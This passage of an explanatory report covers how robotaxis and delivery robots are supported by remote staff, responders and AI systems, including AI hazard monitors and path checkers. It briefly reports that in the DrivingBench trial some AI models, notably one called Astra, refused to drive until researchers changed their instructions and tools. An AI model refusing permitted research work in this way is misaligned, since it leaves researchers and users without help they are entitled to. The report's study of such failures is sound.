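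They would therefore give remote operation its own ODD. It can be larger than the ADS's, since stopping safely at a construction site is easier than driving through it. In another of their examples, the ADS drives on a motorway in dry weather and a remote operator takes over when it rains, because the vehicle can still stop itself safely in rain. Neither the ADS nor the operator may drive in snow. The same limit would apply to remote assistance.

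In an older approach, known as the free corridor, the remote driver keeps enough empty road ahead for the car to brake if the link fails. This is simpler, but queued traffic doesn't leave enough room, and the approach doesn't prevent the driver behind from hitting the car when it brakes.

The paper is a conceptual argument without an experiment. The main difficulty is that the system that stops the vehicle has to understand its surroundings well enough to choose where to stop. Brettin and colleagues accept that such a system would amount to Level 4 automation, but companies often turn to remote driving because Level 4 is hard to build. The vehicle also has to detect when it is no longer in permitted conditions, such as when rain turns to snow.

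One of the four authors works for Vay, the remote-driving company. The proposal would restrict where such a company could operate, but the company would not have to prove that its connection never fails. The authors suggest possible exceptions for people in immediate danger, natural disasters and war zones, where the risk of losing the link may be worth taking.

### Is a car that waits in a live lane at minimal risk?

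In J3016's definition of a minimal risk condition, "minimal" means the lowest risk the vehicle can manage, which may still be high. Brettin and colleagues cite a separate taxonomy that likewise allows a vehicle to reach a minimal risk condition without being in a safe state.

Smith has argued for four years that the standard should limit how risky a stop can be and still count. A car that keeps moving safely while it waits for help, or that stops somewhere acceptable, would qualify as Level 4. If it pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not, Smith says Level 3 is arguably the better label. The reasoning seems to be that a Level 4 system has to complete its own fallback, and a car stuck in traffic until a person resolves the problem has not done so.

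The Level 3 label fits poorly because it requires a person who is ready to drive. A Waymo assistant cannot drive the car, and passengers in Wuhan struggled to reach anyone. But the case for a minimum standard doesn't depend on the label.

J3016 is also inconsistent about stops of this kind, which obstruct the drivers behind in the same way whether an ADS or a remote driver was driving. It accepts a stop in the current path as a minimal risk condition when an ADS makes it. But Brettin and colleagues point out that when a remote driver's connection fails, the standard treats a stop in the lane as "failure mitigation", which it distinguishes from a minimal risk condition.

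The usual reply is that stopping is still safer than guessing, which is right when the car doesn't know whether it is safe to proceed. Industry insiders quoted by HK01 defended the Wuhan stops as a deliberate strategy that a safety check had probably triggered. Koopman also accepts that a robotaxi may be unable to continue, as long as its response avoids unreasonable risk. The Waymo car in Austin stopped in a live lane for the school bus, and the trouble began when it set off again. Smith's comparison with a human driver allows for such a stop, since a human driver should have stopped there too.

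The case for stopping is much weaker for the cars on Wuhan's elevated roads. If they had lost only their connection, they could have continued to the next exit or shoulder without guessing about anything. Stopping on the road was also risky. At 80 km/h, a driver who reacts in 1 second and brakes firmly on a dry road needs nearly 60 metres to stop, and at night may not realise in time that the car ahead is stationary.

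*우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태* (김, 2026) reports an analysis by the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr, which argues that stopping may be the right response for one car but still endanger a city's traffic when dozens of cars stop together. A minimum standard that considers each car separately would miss this risk.

It would also need a time limit. Waiting ten seconds at a dark traffic light is ordinary caution, but a car still there after half an hour is an obstruction. A car whose steering has failed might be unable to meet any floor and would still have to stop where it was. Smith's change would not forbid that stop, but the company could no longer call it a minimal risk condition.

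## What can people in or near the vehicle do that remote staff cannot?

People at the scene can open a robotaxi's doors, look underneath it, drive it by hand or push it. However, keeping staff close to every vehicle is expensive, and a police officer usually needs someone at the company to release the controls. In Dallas in May 2026, a deputy constable spent about three and a half minutes getting an empty Waymo car out of the road while fire crews were arriving at an apartment explosion.

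| Who | What they can do that a remote assistant cannot | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Safety operator aboard | Brake or steer at once, with no delay from a data link | At least one paid person per vehicle, whose attention fades |
| Crew in a following car | See the vehicle from outside and reach it quickly | A second car and at least one more person |
| Retrieval crew | Drive, charge, repair or tow a stranded car | Staff on call across the city, and a wait for them to arrive |
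| Police and firefighters | Take charge of the scene, and break a window if they have to | Time taken from the emergency |
| Passers-by | Push or lift a small robot free | Unpaid effort |

### Safety operators and following cars

Companies use safety operators mostly during testing. In its Nevada plan, Motional (2026) tells first responders to speak first to its staff in the car's front seat or in a trail car directly behind. It uses trail cars only for driverless trips on the Las Vegas Strip. Some of its robotaxis have a red button between the front seats that switches off autonomous mode.

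When Tesla began running robotaxis in Austin without staff inside in January 2026, it moved some of the staff to other cars. The Drive's *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin Without Safety Monitors* (2026) reports that chase cars followed the robotaxis, and that one rider's video seems to show more than one. A person in a chase car cannot grab the wheel, but can walk over to a stopped robotaxi almost immediately. Because the fan-out is at most one robotaxi per person, chase cars make sense for a stage of testing but not for running a large fleet.

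### Why is it hard to watch a machine that rarely fails?

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's 2019 report, the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 100 metres away. It then kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict where she was going.

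The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before reacting, to avoid braking for false alarms. Uber had also set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The safety operator was supposed to make up for these weaknesses. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But the operator looked away from the road for about a third of the trip, often towards a phone that was streaming a television show, and looked up only about a second before impact.

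The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and a lack of measures against "automation complacency", the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one about five months before the crash, and its managers rarely reviewed the video from inside the cars. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

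The phone makes this an extreme case, but people also lose attention without one. In a 1948 experiment, Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer step around a dial for two hours and report its rare double steps. They missed noticeably more of these after the first half hour.

A safety operator may wait far longer than that for a problem. At Goodall's rate of one every 397 hours, an operator working eight-hour shifts would have to act about once every 50 shifts, or ten working weeks.

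Drivers come to trust a system as they use it. Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) gave volunteers cars with driver-assistance features for four weeks. By the end, drivers whose cars helped to steer were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel, as they were at the start.

Even operators who are watching the road may fail to intervene. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), 76 people supervised a car that drove almost perfectly around a test track for about half an hour. The car then failed to avoid an object in its lane, and 21 of them hit it. They were looking at the object but seem to have expected the car to avoid it. A camera that tracks the operator's gaze would not detect that expectation, though it would have detected the operator in Tempe looking at a phone.

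Neither experiment used professional safety operators, who are trained and know that the car is experimental. There is less research on these professionals. Chu, Zong and colleagues (2023), in *Work with AI and Work for AI*, interviewed 26 of them and found that they learn a car's particular weaknesses and adjust their trust to match. This should help with familiar faults, but probably less with failures they have never seen. A second operator can share the work and notice when the first stops paying attention, but this doubles the labour.

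### How police and firefighters take over a robotaxi

Waymo's *Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025) explains how responders can deal with its Jaguar cars. The simplest way to keep one from driving off is to open a door, because the car will not drive itself with a door open. Responders can't put it in park instead while it is in autonomous mode, because the gear selector doesn't respond to a person in that mode. If the doors are locked, they can call Waymo to unlock them or, if they need to get in immediately, break a window.

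Responders can reach Waymo by calling a 24-hour hotline, scanning a code on the front side windows or pressing a button on the steering wheel. To drive the car themselves, they have to identify themselves and ask the staff to authorise manual mode. If they can then change gear, manual mode is on. According to the guide, responders who cannot reach Waymo in an emergency should move the car by whatever means are appropriate, although this will probably damage its sensors.

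Waymo has good reason to check identities, since otherwise anyone who climbed in could ask to drive the car away. But the check takes time during an emergency, when the responder has the least to spare. Motional's plan relies less on remote staff, because a responder can use a key to switch the car to manual mode if no employee is available in an emergency.

People at the scene can do less with Tesla's two-seat Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. They can talk to Tesla's staff through the car's external speakers and ask them to immobilise it, according to Tesla's *Cybercab 2026+ Emergency Response Guide*. To move it, a uniformed responder has to request control from Tesla. In some cases responders can also push the car clear and turn its front tyres by hand, as Gizmodo's *First Responders May Have to Push Tesla's Cybercabs* reports. Pushing the car can overheat the motor unless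 it is in neutral or tow mode.

### What happens at emergency scenes

The best documented case is from Austin, where a gunman opened fire in the city centre shortly before 2 a.m. on 1 March 2026. About eight minutes after the first emergency call, a Waymo car making a U-turn stopped across Nueces Street in front of an ambulance. Bystanders shouted at it and talked about getting in. According to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026), an officer then scanned the code on its window, got in after about 30 seconds, and took nearly another minute to take control and drive it into a parking garage. The ambulance took another route, and Waymo said the whole episode lasted under three minutes.

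Another blockage a few streets away got less attention. Firefighters had set up a corridor for ambulances, but four or five Waymo cars queued at an intersection on it, and ambulances backed up behind them. A fire chief told a city hearing covered by the Austin Chronicle that officers and firefighters waved the cars on for several minutes, through several cycles of the traffic light. The cars moved only after somebody contacted Waymo's remote staff.

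Waymo's guide states that its cars are designed to respond to customary instructions from responders, but in Austin they did not do so reliably. A police lieutenant told the hearing that officers had noticed the problem in July 2023 and that driverless cars obey traffic signals more than they obey officers. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that on 6 November 2026, a Waymo car on a San Francisco highway tried to get past patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

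| Date and place | What happened | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023, San Francisco | Robotaxis blocked firehouse driveways twice, and one parked on a fire hose | Another firehouse had to send an ambulance |
| October 2025, Austin | A Waymo car backed over a hose at a fire | It was stuck once the hose filled with water |
| 1 March 2026, Austin | One car blocked an ambulance, and four or five more held up others | An officer drove the first away in under three minutes; the others took several minutes |
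| Reported March 2026, Las Vegas | Zoox cars got stuck in an area that police activity had blocked | About 10 minutes |
| May 2026, Dallas | A Waymo car stood sideways in a street near an apartment explosion | A deputy constable drove it away after three and a half minutes |

The San Francisco cases come from the Los Angeles Times' *San Francisco's fire chief is fed up with robotaxis* (2023), and the Las Vegas case comes from Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* (2026). All of these delays were much shorter than the 53 minutes a dispatcher spent on hold during the San Francisco blackout.

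KERA News' *Oak Cliff apartment explosion first responder was blocked by a Waymo* (2026) describes body camera footage of deputy constable Jonathan Banda trying to move a Waymo car in Dallas. He repeatedly told the car to go forward and reached in to grab its steering wheel before it connected him to an assistant. The assistant asked him to wait, reported a problem with the system more than 30 seconds later, and then asked for his agency and badge number before he could move the car.

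Waymo disputes that the car was in the way, saying it was yielding in the middle of a three-point turn and that other vehicles passed unimpeded. But a gap wide enough for a car may be too narrow for a fire engine. Banda could hear sirens, and FOX 35 Orlando's *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* quotes him as saying that another engine was coming down the street with hoses when he got control of the car.

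These cases do not show how often robotaxis obstruct first responders. San Francisco's fire department logged at least 39 reports in the first half of 2023. Austin has logged 248 since 2023, but that figure also includes collisions and near misses, and the city does not verify the reports. Austin's emergency medical service said the blockage on Nueces Street had no significant effect on patient care. Still, NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers on 8 July that it had found "a clear pattern" of interference with first responders, and that emergency scenes are not rare edge cases.

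Keeping the cars away from emergencies would make the phone call unnecessary. Austin expects companies to set up a geofence, a boundary their cars must not cross, about 1,000 feet around a major emergency. Officials said Waymo's geofence on 1 March was slow to appear and significantly smaller than that.

### Crews who collect stranded cars

Remote staff cannot solve some problems. After the 4 July fireworks in 2026, dozens of Waymo cars stalled in gridlock in San Francisco and several ran out of battery, according to The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026). A remote assistant can suggest a path, but a car with a flat battery still needs a tow. In November, Waymo cars stopped in flooded San Francisco streets, one of them in the middle of a crosswalk, before the company paused its service in the city.

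Waymo has its own roadside crews to deal with stranded cars, but they have to drive through the traffic those cars are holding up. Police officers may already be there, so it is tempting to ask them instead. TechCrunch's *Waymo relies on firefighters and police to bail out stuck robotaxis* identified at least six cases in which first responders had to deal with a stuck car. In Redwood City, California, the highway patrol had turned traffic around and a Waymo car could not follow. A Waymo employee wanted officers to drive the car away and arrange a ride for its passenger.

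### Robots on the pavement

Strangers can easily push a delivery robot out of a rut, though they can do little for a robotaxi. Companies supervise delivery robots much as they do robotaxis. Starship's robots mostly drive themselves and request help when they need it, while Coco began with people driving each robot remotely. At Serve Robotics, supervisors check street crossings.

Remote supervisors can also act on a signal from the wrong bystander. In September 2022, a Serve robot in Los Angeles reached the yellow tape around a police scene, and its supervisor stopped it. Somebody lifted the tape, apparently to let the robot through, and the supervisor sent it past the officers.

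No public figure shows how often people free these robots. For *Sharing the Sidewalk* (2023), Weinberg, Dwyer and colleagues watched a trial in Pittsburgh and interviewed people on the street. They saw passers-by help stuck robots, as pedestrians did in the snow in Tallinn, but they also saw robots distract and obstruct people. A company that counts only the requests its own staff answer would miss this unpaid help, and might overestimate how well its robots cope with kerbs and snow.

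A stopped robot is a much bigger problem for a wheelchair user than for someone who can step around it. In October 2019, Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh, was crossing a four-lane road in a wheelchair when a Starship robot, waiting to cross, blocked the kerb ramp ahead. This left Ackerman in the road with the lights about to change. A remote supervisor could have moved the robot, but only after noticing the problem, and Ackerman had only seconds to get off the road. The university paused the trial after the incident.

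In September 2025, a man on a mobility scooter in West Hollywood posted a video of his collision with a Serve robot that had cut in front of him and stopped. It is unclear how common such problems are because companies rarely publish counts of blocked ramps, and no one records the detours wheelchair users take.

### The police robot in Times Square

In September 2023, New York's police began testing a K5, a wheeled security robot made by Knightscope, in the Times Square subway station. It weighed about 180 kilograms and had cameras and a button that connected people to a staff member. The city rented it for about $9 an hour, which Mayor Eric Adams pointed out was below the minimum wage.

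Comparing the robot's rent with the minimum wage left out the cost of the police officer who was to accompany it on patrol from midnight to 6 a.m. Even a new officer's pay was about three times the rent. The robot could record video, but it could not climb stairs, make an arrest or help somebody who had fallen, so the officer could do nearly everything useful without it. If the officer also had to look after the robot, the trial may have reduced policing in the station.

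The New York Times reported that by February 2024 the robot was standing in an empty shop in the station. The city said only that the trial was complete and did not publish an evaluation, so the official reason for not continuing is unknown. The need for an escort seems reason enough, since a robot with an escort saves labour only if the escort can eventually leave or look after several robots at once.

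### Who bears the cost?

Smith argues that first responders in cities such as San Francisco and Austin are "effectively subsidizing" automated vehicles. According to SFCTA, San Francisco officials and Waymo both accepted at the March 2026 hearing on the blackout that companies rely too much on first responders to remove disabled cars.

The companies have responded mainly by training first responders. Waymo says it has trained more than 35,000 in person at over 150 agencies, and it has helped create an online course. The training probably saves time. The officer in Austin knew to scan the code and had the car moving within a couple of minutes, whereas in 2023 a San Francisco firefighter had to smash a robotaxi's window.

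But training also takes public employees' time. One hour for each of those 35,000 people would total 35,000 hours, much of it presumably on public pay. The Texas transport department and the US government also paid for a 20-month project to write guides for responders, which Trefz, Ivie and colleagues describe in *First Responder Interactions with Automated Vehicles* (2025). And responders still have to do the work after they are trained. Bilal Mahmood, the supervisor who called the San Francisco hearing, complained that Waymo still expected first responders to provide roadside assistance and was only offering to train them to do it better, Futurism reports.

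It is therefore fair to call this help a subsidy, though nobody has worked out how large it is. The amount of labour may be small, since first responders moved only two of the roughly 63 cars that people had to retrieve after the blackout. The larger problem is that responders have to do this work during emergencies. Human drivers also block ambulances, but an officer can usually tell them to move.

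*California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026) reports that California will require companies to send their own technicians from July 2028, and will fine them if a car blocks first responders for more than 30 minutes. The blockages in Austin on 1 March and in Dallas lasted only minutes, so a fine with that threshold would not have applied to them.

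## Can an AI system provide the support?

AI systems can do parts of the support work, but most of the published results come from simulation or recorded video. In *AutoAgent0* (2026), which has one of the strongest results, an AI system raised the share of simulated routes a car completed successfully from 63% to 83%, mostly by preventing collisions and partly by getting stuck cars moving again. On real streets, Waymo gives its driving software hints from a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and produces text. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) gives no error rates for these hints.

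An AI system could detect when a vehicle is in a situation it can't handle, answer questions that would otherwise go to a remote assistant, sort requests by urgency, or check a person's answer before the vehicle acts on it.

### Noticing that something is wrong

Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a monitor for hazards that depend on context, such as traffic lights carried as cargo on a lorry. The monitor is meant to run in the car alongside the driving software. It sends five frames from the forward camera, taken one per second, to a vision-language model from Nvidia with a short instruction. The model replies "Normal", "Anomaly" or "Unknown", and a reply of "Anomaly" would make the car switch to its fallback. Each check took about half a second on a high-end graphics card.

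The researchers ran the monitor on 224 video clips made for practising the British driving theory test. It flagged 51 (77%) of the 66 stretches that contained a hazard, but also 84 of the 180 normal ones. At that rate, checking every two seconds would produce about 840 false alarms in an hour of uneventful driving.

The paper also reports that 83% of alarms were correct, but this figure comes from still photographs of road surfaces, 79% of which showed damage. A monitor that raised an alarm for every photograph would have been right 79% of the time. Hazards are much rarer in ordinary driving. If one stretch of video in 1,000 contained a hazard, the video monitor would raise about 600 false alarms for every correct one.

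When the model was compressed to save memory, the most compressed version did slightly better than a less compressed one on photographs but caught only seven of the 66 hazards on video. A developer who tested only on photographs would have missed this failure.

Ignoring brief alarms reduces false alarms but can also suppress a real warning. In *LSRE* (2025), a filter of this kind cut false alarms from 8.3% to 1% of frames during 30 minutes of simulated normal driving, or from about two and a half minutes to 18 seconds. For comparison, *AutoAgent0* used a monitor that intervened only after three warnings in a row. In one simulated encounter, the warnings did not last that long, and the car hit a pedestrian.

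Other monitors are much faster because they don't use a large language model. In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) predict collisions from how the parts of Baidu's Apollo driving software interact over time. In simulation, their monitor took 2.5 milliseconds and typically gave 2.8 to 4.2 seconds of warning. They measured its detection rate at a setting where 5% of safe frames raise a false alarm. A car at 50 km/h that reacts in half a second and brakes firmly needs about 2.5 seconds to stop. The warning is therefore just long enough for the car to brake by itself, but far too short to bring in a remote assistant.

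*Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (Ronecker, Foutter and colleagues, 2025) compares parts of the camera image with a database of scenes that the car handles well. In simulation, the better version of the method performed about as well as GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and also showed where in the image the anomaly was. However, the method could flag unusual scenes that are harmless and miss dangers in familiar ones.

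Some newer driving models state their reasoning before they plan a path, so a monitor can also check whether the plan matches the reasoning. For example, a model might state that it will slow down for a pedestrian and then plan to accelerate. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tests monitors that look for such contradictions, but only nine of its 100 test cases were unsafe, too few to estimate the detection rate reliably.

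### Answering the car's question

AutoAgent0 does something close to a remote assistant's job when a car is stuck:

1. A detector that is separate from the driving software works out what is around the car, and a vision-language model helps to remove errors.
2. The driving software proposes paths. Fixed rules reject any that would probably cause a collision, leave the road or make too little progress.
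3. If no path passes, the vision-language model gets the front-camera image and the reasons for the rejection. It picks a manoeuvre from a menu that includes braking, creeping forward, going round an obstacle and reversing.
4. Ordinary software turns that choice into exact paths by trying different speeds and distances, and the rules check each one.
5. If they all fail, the model gets the reasons and chooses again. After three unsuccessful choices, the car brakes.

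A decision takes seconds, so the system calls the model for a manoeuvre only when the driving software has no acceptable plan. The main tests used Anthropic's Opus 5 and a set of simulated routes with unusual obstacles. They show what each part of the system adds:

| Setup | Successful routes | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| Driving software alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| Rules reject unsafe paths and the car brakes | 60.0% | 0.095 |
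| The same, with better detection | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| The same, with the model choosing manoeuvres | 83.4% | 0.145 |
| The same, with perfect knowledge of the scene | 90.3% | 0.110 |

Letting the model choose manoeuvres raised the success rate by nine percentage points but almost tripled collisions, because a moving car can hit something. The simulation probably overstates the benefit for a robotaxi, since a simulated car that stays stopped too long fails its route, whereas a robotaxi can wait for a person to help. As with remote driving, moving is easiest to justify when the car is stopped in a fast lane or in front of an ambulance.

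The system has to choose well, because the car did worse when manoeuvres were picked from the menu at random than when it simply braked. For the same number of attempts, giving the model the reasons for each rejection raised the success rate from 77% to 83%.

The models also differed in how they dealt with mistakes. In one blocked lane, the small model Qwen3.5-9B misjudged how the blocking vehicle was moving. It changed manoeuvres several times without correcting the error, and the run ended with a collision and a timeout. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also misjudged the vehicle's movement, but it braked and waited, then identified the vehicle as stationary and went round it. Opus 5 reversed to make room before passing on the right.

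*LeAD* (2025) describes a similar simulated case in which a language model got a blocked car moving again by telling it to change lanes. Neither paper shows how often a model would correctly answer a factual question, such as whether a school bus has its signals on.

### Sorting requests

In *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025), a human fleet manager ranks requests and forwards them to remote operators. People find this kind of work harder as the number of requests grows. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) tested operators with one to four simultaneous requests from vehicles at road works. With four requests at once, requests went unattended the longest and the differences between operators were largest. Motional has said it wants AI to learn to prioritise requests.

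*FleetAgent* (Peng, Chen et al., 2026) describes a system that could take over the ranking. Each car sends a message listing nearby lanes and road edges, the objects it has detected, their predicted movements and its own planned path. The message is about 40 kilobytes, roughly 625 times smaller than a set of the car's camera images, and takes 80 to 200 milliseconds to send over a public 5G network. In the cloud, the system picks out the items that matter most to the planned path. A language model then describes the scene, explains and evaluates the plan, and gives it an urgency score from 0 to 10.

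Scoring a request takes 4.4 seconds on one data-centre processor. In the earlier power cut example of 8,500 requests an hour, about 11 such processors could score every request one at a time, while answering the requests would take 142 people.

FleetAgent's scores failed in 12.1% of test cases, meaning they were lower than the score human reviewers had approved or more than two points higher. GPT-4o failed in 13.6% of cases when it got the same information as text, so FleetAgent's special training improved the scores only slightly. The test used recorded drives, some with deliberately flawed plans, and no remote operators took part.

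The scoring scale also suits ordinary days better than a blackout. A score of 0 means that a plan is safe and efficient, 5 that it is safe but inefficient, and 10 that there is immediate danger. Hundreds of cars waiting at dark traffic lights should all score about 5, so the scores would not show which to help first. FleetAgent scores each car separately, so it would not identify the one car whose release would free the three behind it. It also depends on the car's own list of objects, so if the car hasn't recognised a construction zone, the message won't include it.

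### Checking a person's answer

The rules in AutoAgent0 are the closest published method to a check on remote advice, though they check paths proposed by software. They compare each path with the detected scene, score it for collisions, time to collision, staying on the road, lane keeping and progress, and then accept it or reject it with reasons. Checking a path takes about 14 milliseconds on average, so a car could check one drawn by a remote assistant before following it. Waymo says its cars have a similar layer that checks every proposed path against the limits of physics and traffic law.

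Such a check depends on what the car has recognised. It would not have caught the wrong answer in the Austin school bus case, because the road past the bus was clear and the car had not determined whether the bus's signals were active.

A developer could instead have a vision-language model answer the same question without giving it the person's reply. If the two answers differed, the car would stay where it was while another assistant decided. Tandon and colleagues similarly want cars to check that instructions from people nearby are feasible, lawful and safe before following them. But they cite research showing that vision-language models struggle to interpret a pedestrian's moving gestures.

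This kind of second opinion would take up staff time. Suppose the model wrongly disagreed with one answer in ten. On the ordinary day in the earlier example, 3,000 requests an hour would produce 300 extra reviews, which the spare assistants could handle. During the power cut nobody would be free, and the extra reviews would make the queue longer.

### When the driver and the checker miss the same hazards

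Suppose the driving software misses 1% of hazards and a checker also misses 1%. If their misses are independent, both miss 1% of 1%, or one hazard in 10,000. But if the checker also misses half of the hazards that the driver misses, both miss one in 200, which is 50 times as many. The general rule is:

Chance that both miss = chance that the driver misses × chance that the checker misses what the driver missed

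| Share of the driver's misses that the checker also misses | Hazards that both miss, out of 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 10 |
| 10% | 100 |
| 50% | 500 |
| 100% | 1,000 |

The checker misses 1,000 of the 100,000 hazards in every row, so it would score 99% in each on a test of randomly chosen hazards. To measure how much protection it adds, a developer has to test it on hazards that the driver missed.

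An AI driver and an AI checker are more likely to make the same mistakes if they share training data, because two models that have never seen freshly poured concrete may both treat it as road. Sharing a camera has the same effect, because mud or low sun hides the same pedestrian from both. Sharing power or a computer is worse still, since a single fault can stop both systems.

Waymo's system may have some of this overlap. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) says that the same foundation model underlies the driver, the simulator that trains it and the "Critic" that looks for bad driving. Waymo argues that without a good critic, the driver risks "grading its own homework", but a critic built from the same model could miss the same errors. Waymo also describes the onboard layer that checks paths as independent, but the 2025 post lists signals for checking paths among the foundation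 model's outputs. If the layer relies on those signals, it could miss the same objects as the model.

The AutoAgent0 results may reflect the same problem. The system prevented about 55% of the failures of two driving programs that were not used in its detector. It prevented only 35% of the failures of a third program, BridgeDrive, which supplied most of the detector. Shared errors could explain the difference, but BridgeDrive was already the best driver, so its failures may have been harder to prevent.

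A remote assistant is also only partly independent of the software. They don't share its training data, but they see the scene through the same cameras.

### Can other machines see what the vehicle can't?

A roadside sensor views the road from a different position than the vehicle, so the two should be less likely to miss the same objects. Suppose a delivery robot is about to cross a 7-metre road at 1.5 metres a second, which takes 4.7 seconds. A car at 50 km/h covers 65 metres in that time, but a parked van may block the robot's view beyond 20 metres. A camera on a pole can see over the van. A roadside computer detects the approaching car and sends its position and speed to the robot, which waits. If the message takes 200 milliseconds to arrive, the car is only about 3 metres closer than reported.

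The robot has to know its own position to use this information, and tall buildings can cause satellite positioning errors of many metres. The sensor may also share its power supply with the traffic lights, so a blackout like San Francisco's could disable it when vehicles need it most.

DAIR-V2X, a Chinese dataset from 2022, contains about 71,000 frames recorded by real sensors on cars and at the roadside. Researchers can use such recordings to test whether adding the roadside view helps software detect more objects, but not whether it makes a vehicle drive more safely.

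Support can also come as a data feed. Tandon and colleagues describe the Work Zone Data Exchange, a US government project that publishes lane closures and detours in a form that software can read. A feed like this might have helped the Waymo cars that failed to recognise freeway construction zones, because it doesn't depend on a car's cameras. However, coverage is limited, and workers can move cones before anyone updates the feed. Maps of kerb ramps, which would be useful to a delivery robot, can also be out of date. San Francisco updates its map about once a quarter, so the map can't show what is blocking a ramp today.

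A drone could show what is beyond a blocked junction without any fixed equipment, but it has to get there first, and many small drones can fly for only about half an hour on one charge. Military units already use drones to scout for ground robots. A robotaxi company may find it more practical to use the cameras on another of its cars nearby.

### What has worked on real vehicles

In Waymo's example of a burning vehicle, the lanes around it may be physically clear, but the vision-language model can signal that the car should turn round or take another route. Waymo uses the model only for advice, because it says such models are too slow for real-time control and inaccurate at spatial reasoning on their own. This is probably the most extensive use of an AI supporter on public roads, but without error rates nobody outside the company can tell how much it helps.

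In *DrivingBench*, Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler (2026) let four general-purpose models drive a real Toyota Corolla around cones on a 127-metre course in a car park, with a safety driver who could brake. Each model used camera images to set the steering and speed, and the car kept moving while the model worked out its next command. Only GPT-6 Astra finished the course, on its second attempt, after nearly five minutes. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got 45% of the way, and the other two failed at the first corner.

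Some failures came from acting on outdated images, which is also a problem for human remote drivers. Others came from misjudging which side of a line of cones the lane was on, a mistake a remote assistant has to avoid when telling a car which lane is closed. Some models, particularly Astra, also refused to drive until the researchers changed the instructions and tools. A support system that sometimes refused to help would leave some cars stranded.

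In *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Systems with On-Board Deployed Large Language Models* (2025), a small language model running on a robot's own computer freed the robot after it crashed into a wall. The model received two seconds of speed and distance readings and commanded the robot to reverse, after which it continued along its track. This shows that such a model can work without a data link. But the readings included a line stating that the robot had crashed, so the model did not have to detect the crash itself.

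### Software or people?

The case for using software is strongest for the tasks that people do badly. Software can check a car every second for hundreds of hours, whereas a safety operator's attention starts to fade within the first hour. It can also handle a sudden surge in requests if the company has enough processors. If software could answer most requests, cars could request help more often without the extra staff and delays that Koopman describes.

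But software also repeats its mistakes. If a model misreads a dark traffic light, every car that sends it a similar picture may go at the wrong moment, whereas a misreading by one of 70 human assistants affects one car. People make different errors from the driving software and from each other, so they are more useful as a check than their average accuracy suggests.

People may also know things that no camera shows, such as plans to close a street for a parade this afternoon. In *Tesla says its US-based robotaxi support is better than Waymo's Philippines team*, Thubron reports Tesla's argument that its American staff know local road rules better. Tesla has an interest in saying so, and the assistant who misjudged the Austin school bus was also in the United States, though more than 1,000 miles away.

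Accountability is another reason to keep people involved. Investigators can ask a human assistant what they saw and why they answered as they did, but an AI model's explanation may not match what produced its answer.

For now, software seems better suited to noticing problems, sorting requests and checking paths than to answering questions where a mistake could hurt someone. Companies could test whether this is still true by having a model answer real requests, without acting on its answers, while human assistants handle them as usual. They could then count how often the model is wrong, and how often it and the assistant are both wrong on the same request. Waymo already records every remote assistance interaction, so it probably has the data to do this.

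## How are ground robots supported in urban combat, and how do they fail?

A military ground robot in Ukraine often has a driver several kilometres away, a drone overhead that watches for attackers, and a repair team dug in behind the front. Many robots still fail to arrive, because enemy drones hit them, rough ground stops them or the radio link drops. Most of the evidence comes from fields, tree lines and villages. The best documented trial among buildings is Russia's in Syria, where operators could control a robot the size of a small tank from at most 300 to 500 metres away.

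### Why tanks in towns need infantry

Long before they had robots, armies learned that armoured vehicles do badly alone in towns. The U.S. Army's *Light Infantry and Armored Vehicle Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures*, part of an older manual on urban operations, explains why. Crews see poorly through the small windows in their armour, and smoke or dust can blind them. A tank's main gun cannot point steeply upwards, so the tank has to stand about 90 metres back to hit the ninth or tenth storey of a building. Attackers with anti-tank weapons can use buildings as cover and fire from the side, behind or above.

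The Army responded by pairing the tank with soldiers on foot. The soldiers normally go first, find the enemy and keep enemy infantry away from the tank, which follows and fires at the targets they find. The tank is in most danger while the soldiers clear a building, because it has to stay almost still with nobody watching its flanks.

Russian columns drove into Grozny, the capital of Chechnya, at the end of 1994 without infantry on foot to escort them, and lost 105 of 120 tanks and personnel carriers, according to Strategic Forum. The losses also had other causes. Many soldiers were asleep in the carriers, the tank crews had no machine-gun ammunition, and the defence minister had boasted of taking the city in two hours.

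Johnstone and Jordan (2025), both armour officers, note in *Tanks in Cities* that the US Army's 2024 manual still tells units to put infantry on foot in the lead. They think this is too rigid and prefer a 2022 manual that lets either tanks or infantry lead, depending on the threat. In Hue, Vietnam, in 1968, a heavily armoured tank sometimes went ahead to draw fire. Infantry saw where the fire came from and directed a lighter vehicle to destroy the position. The infantry was close by even then, so the example supports letting a tank go first but not sending it without an escort.

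### What changes when nobody is aboard?

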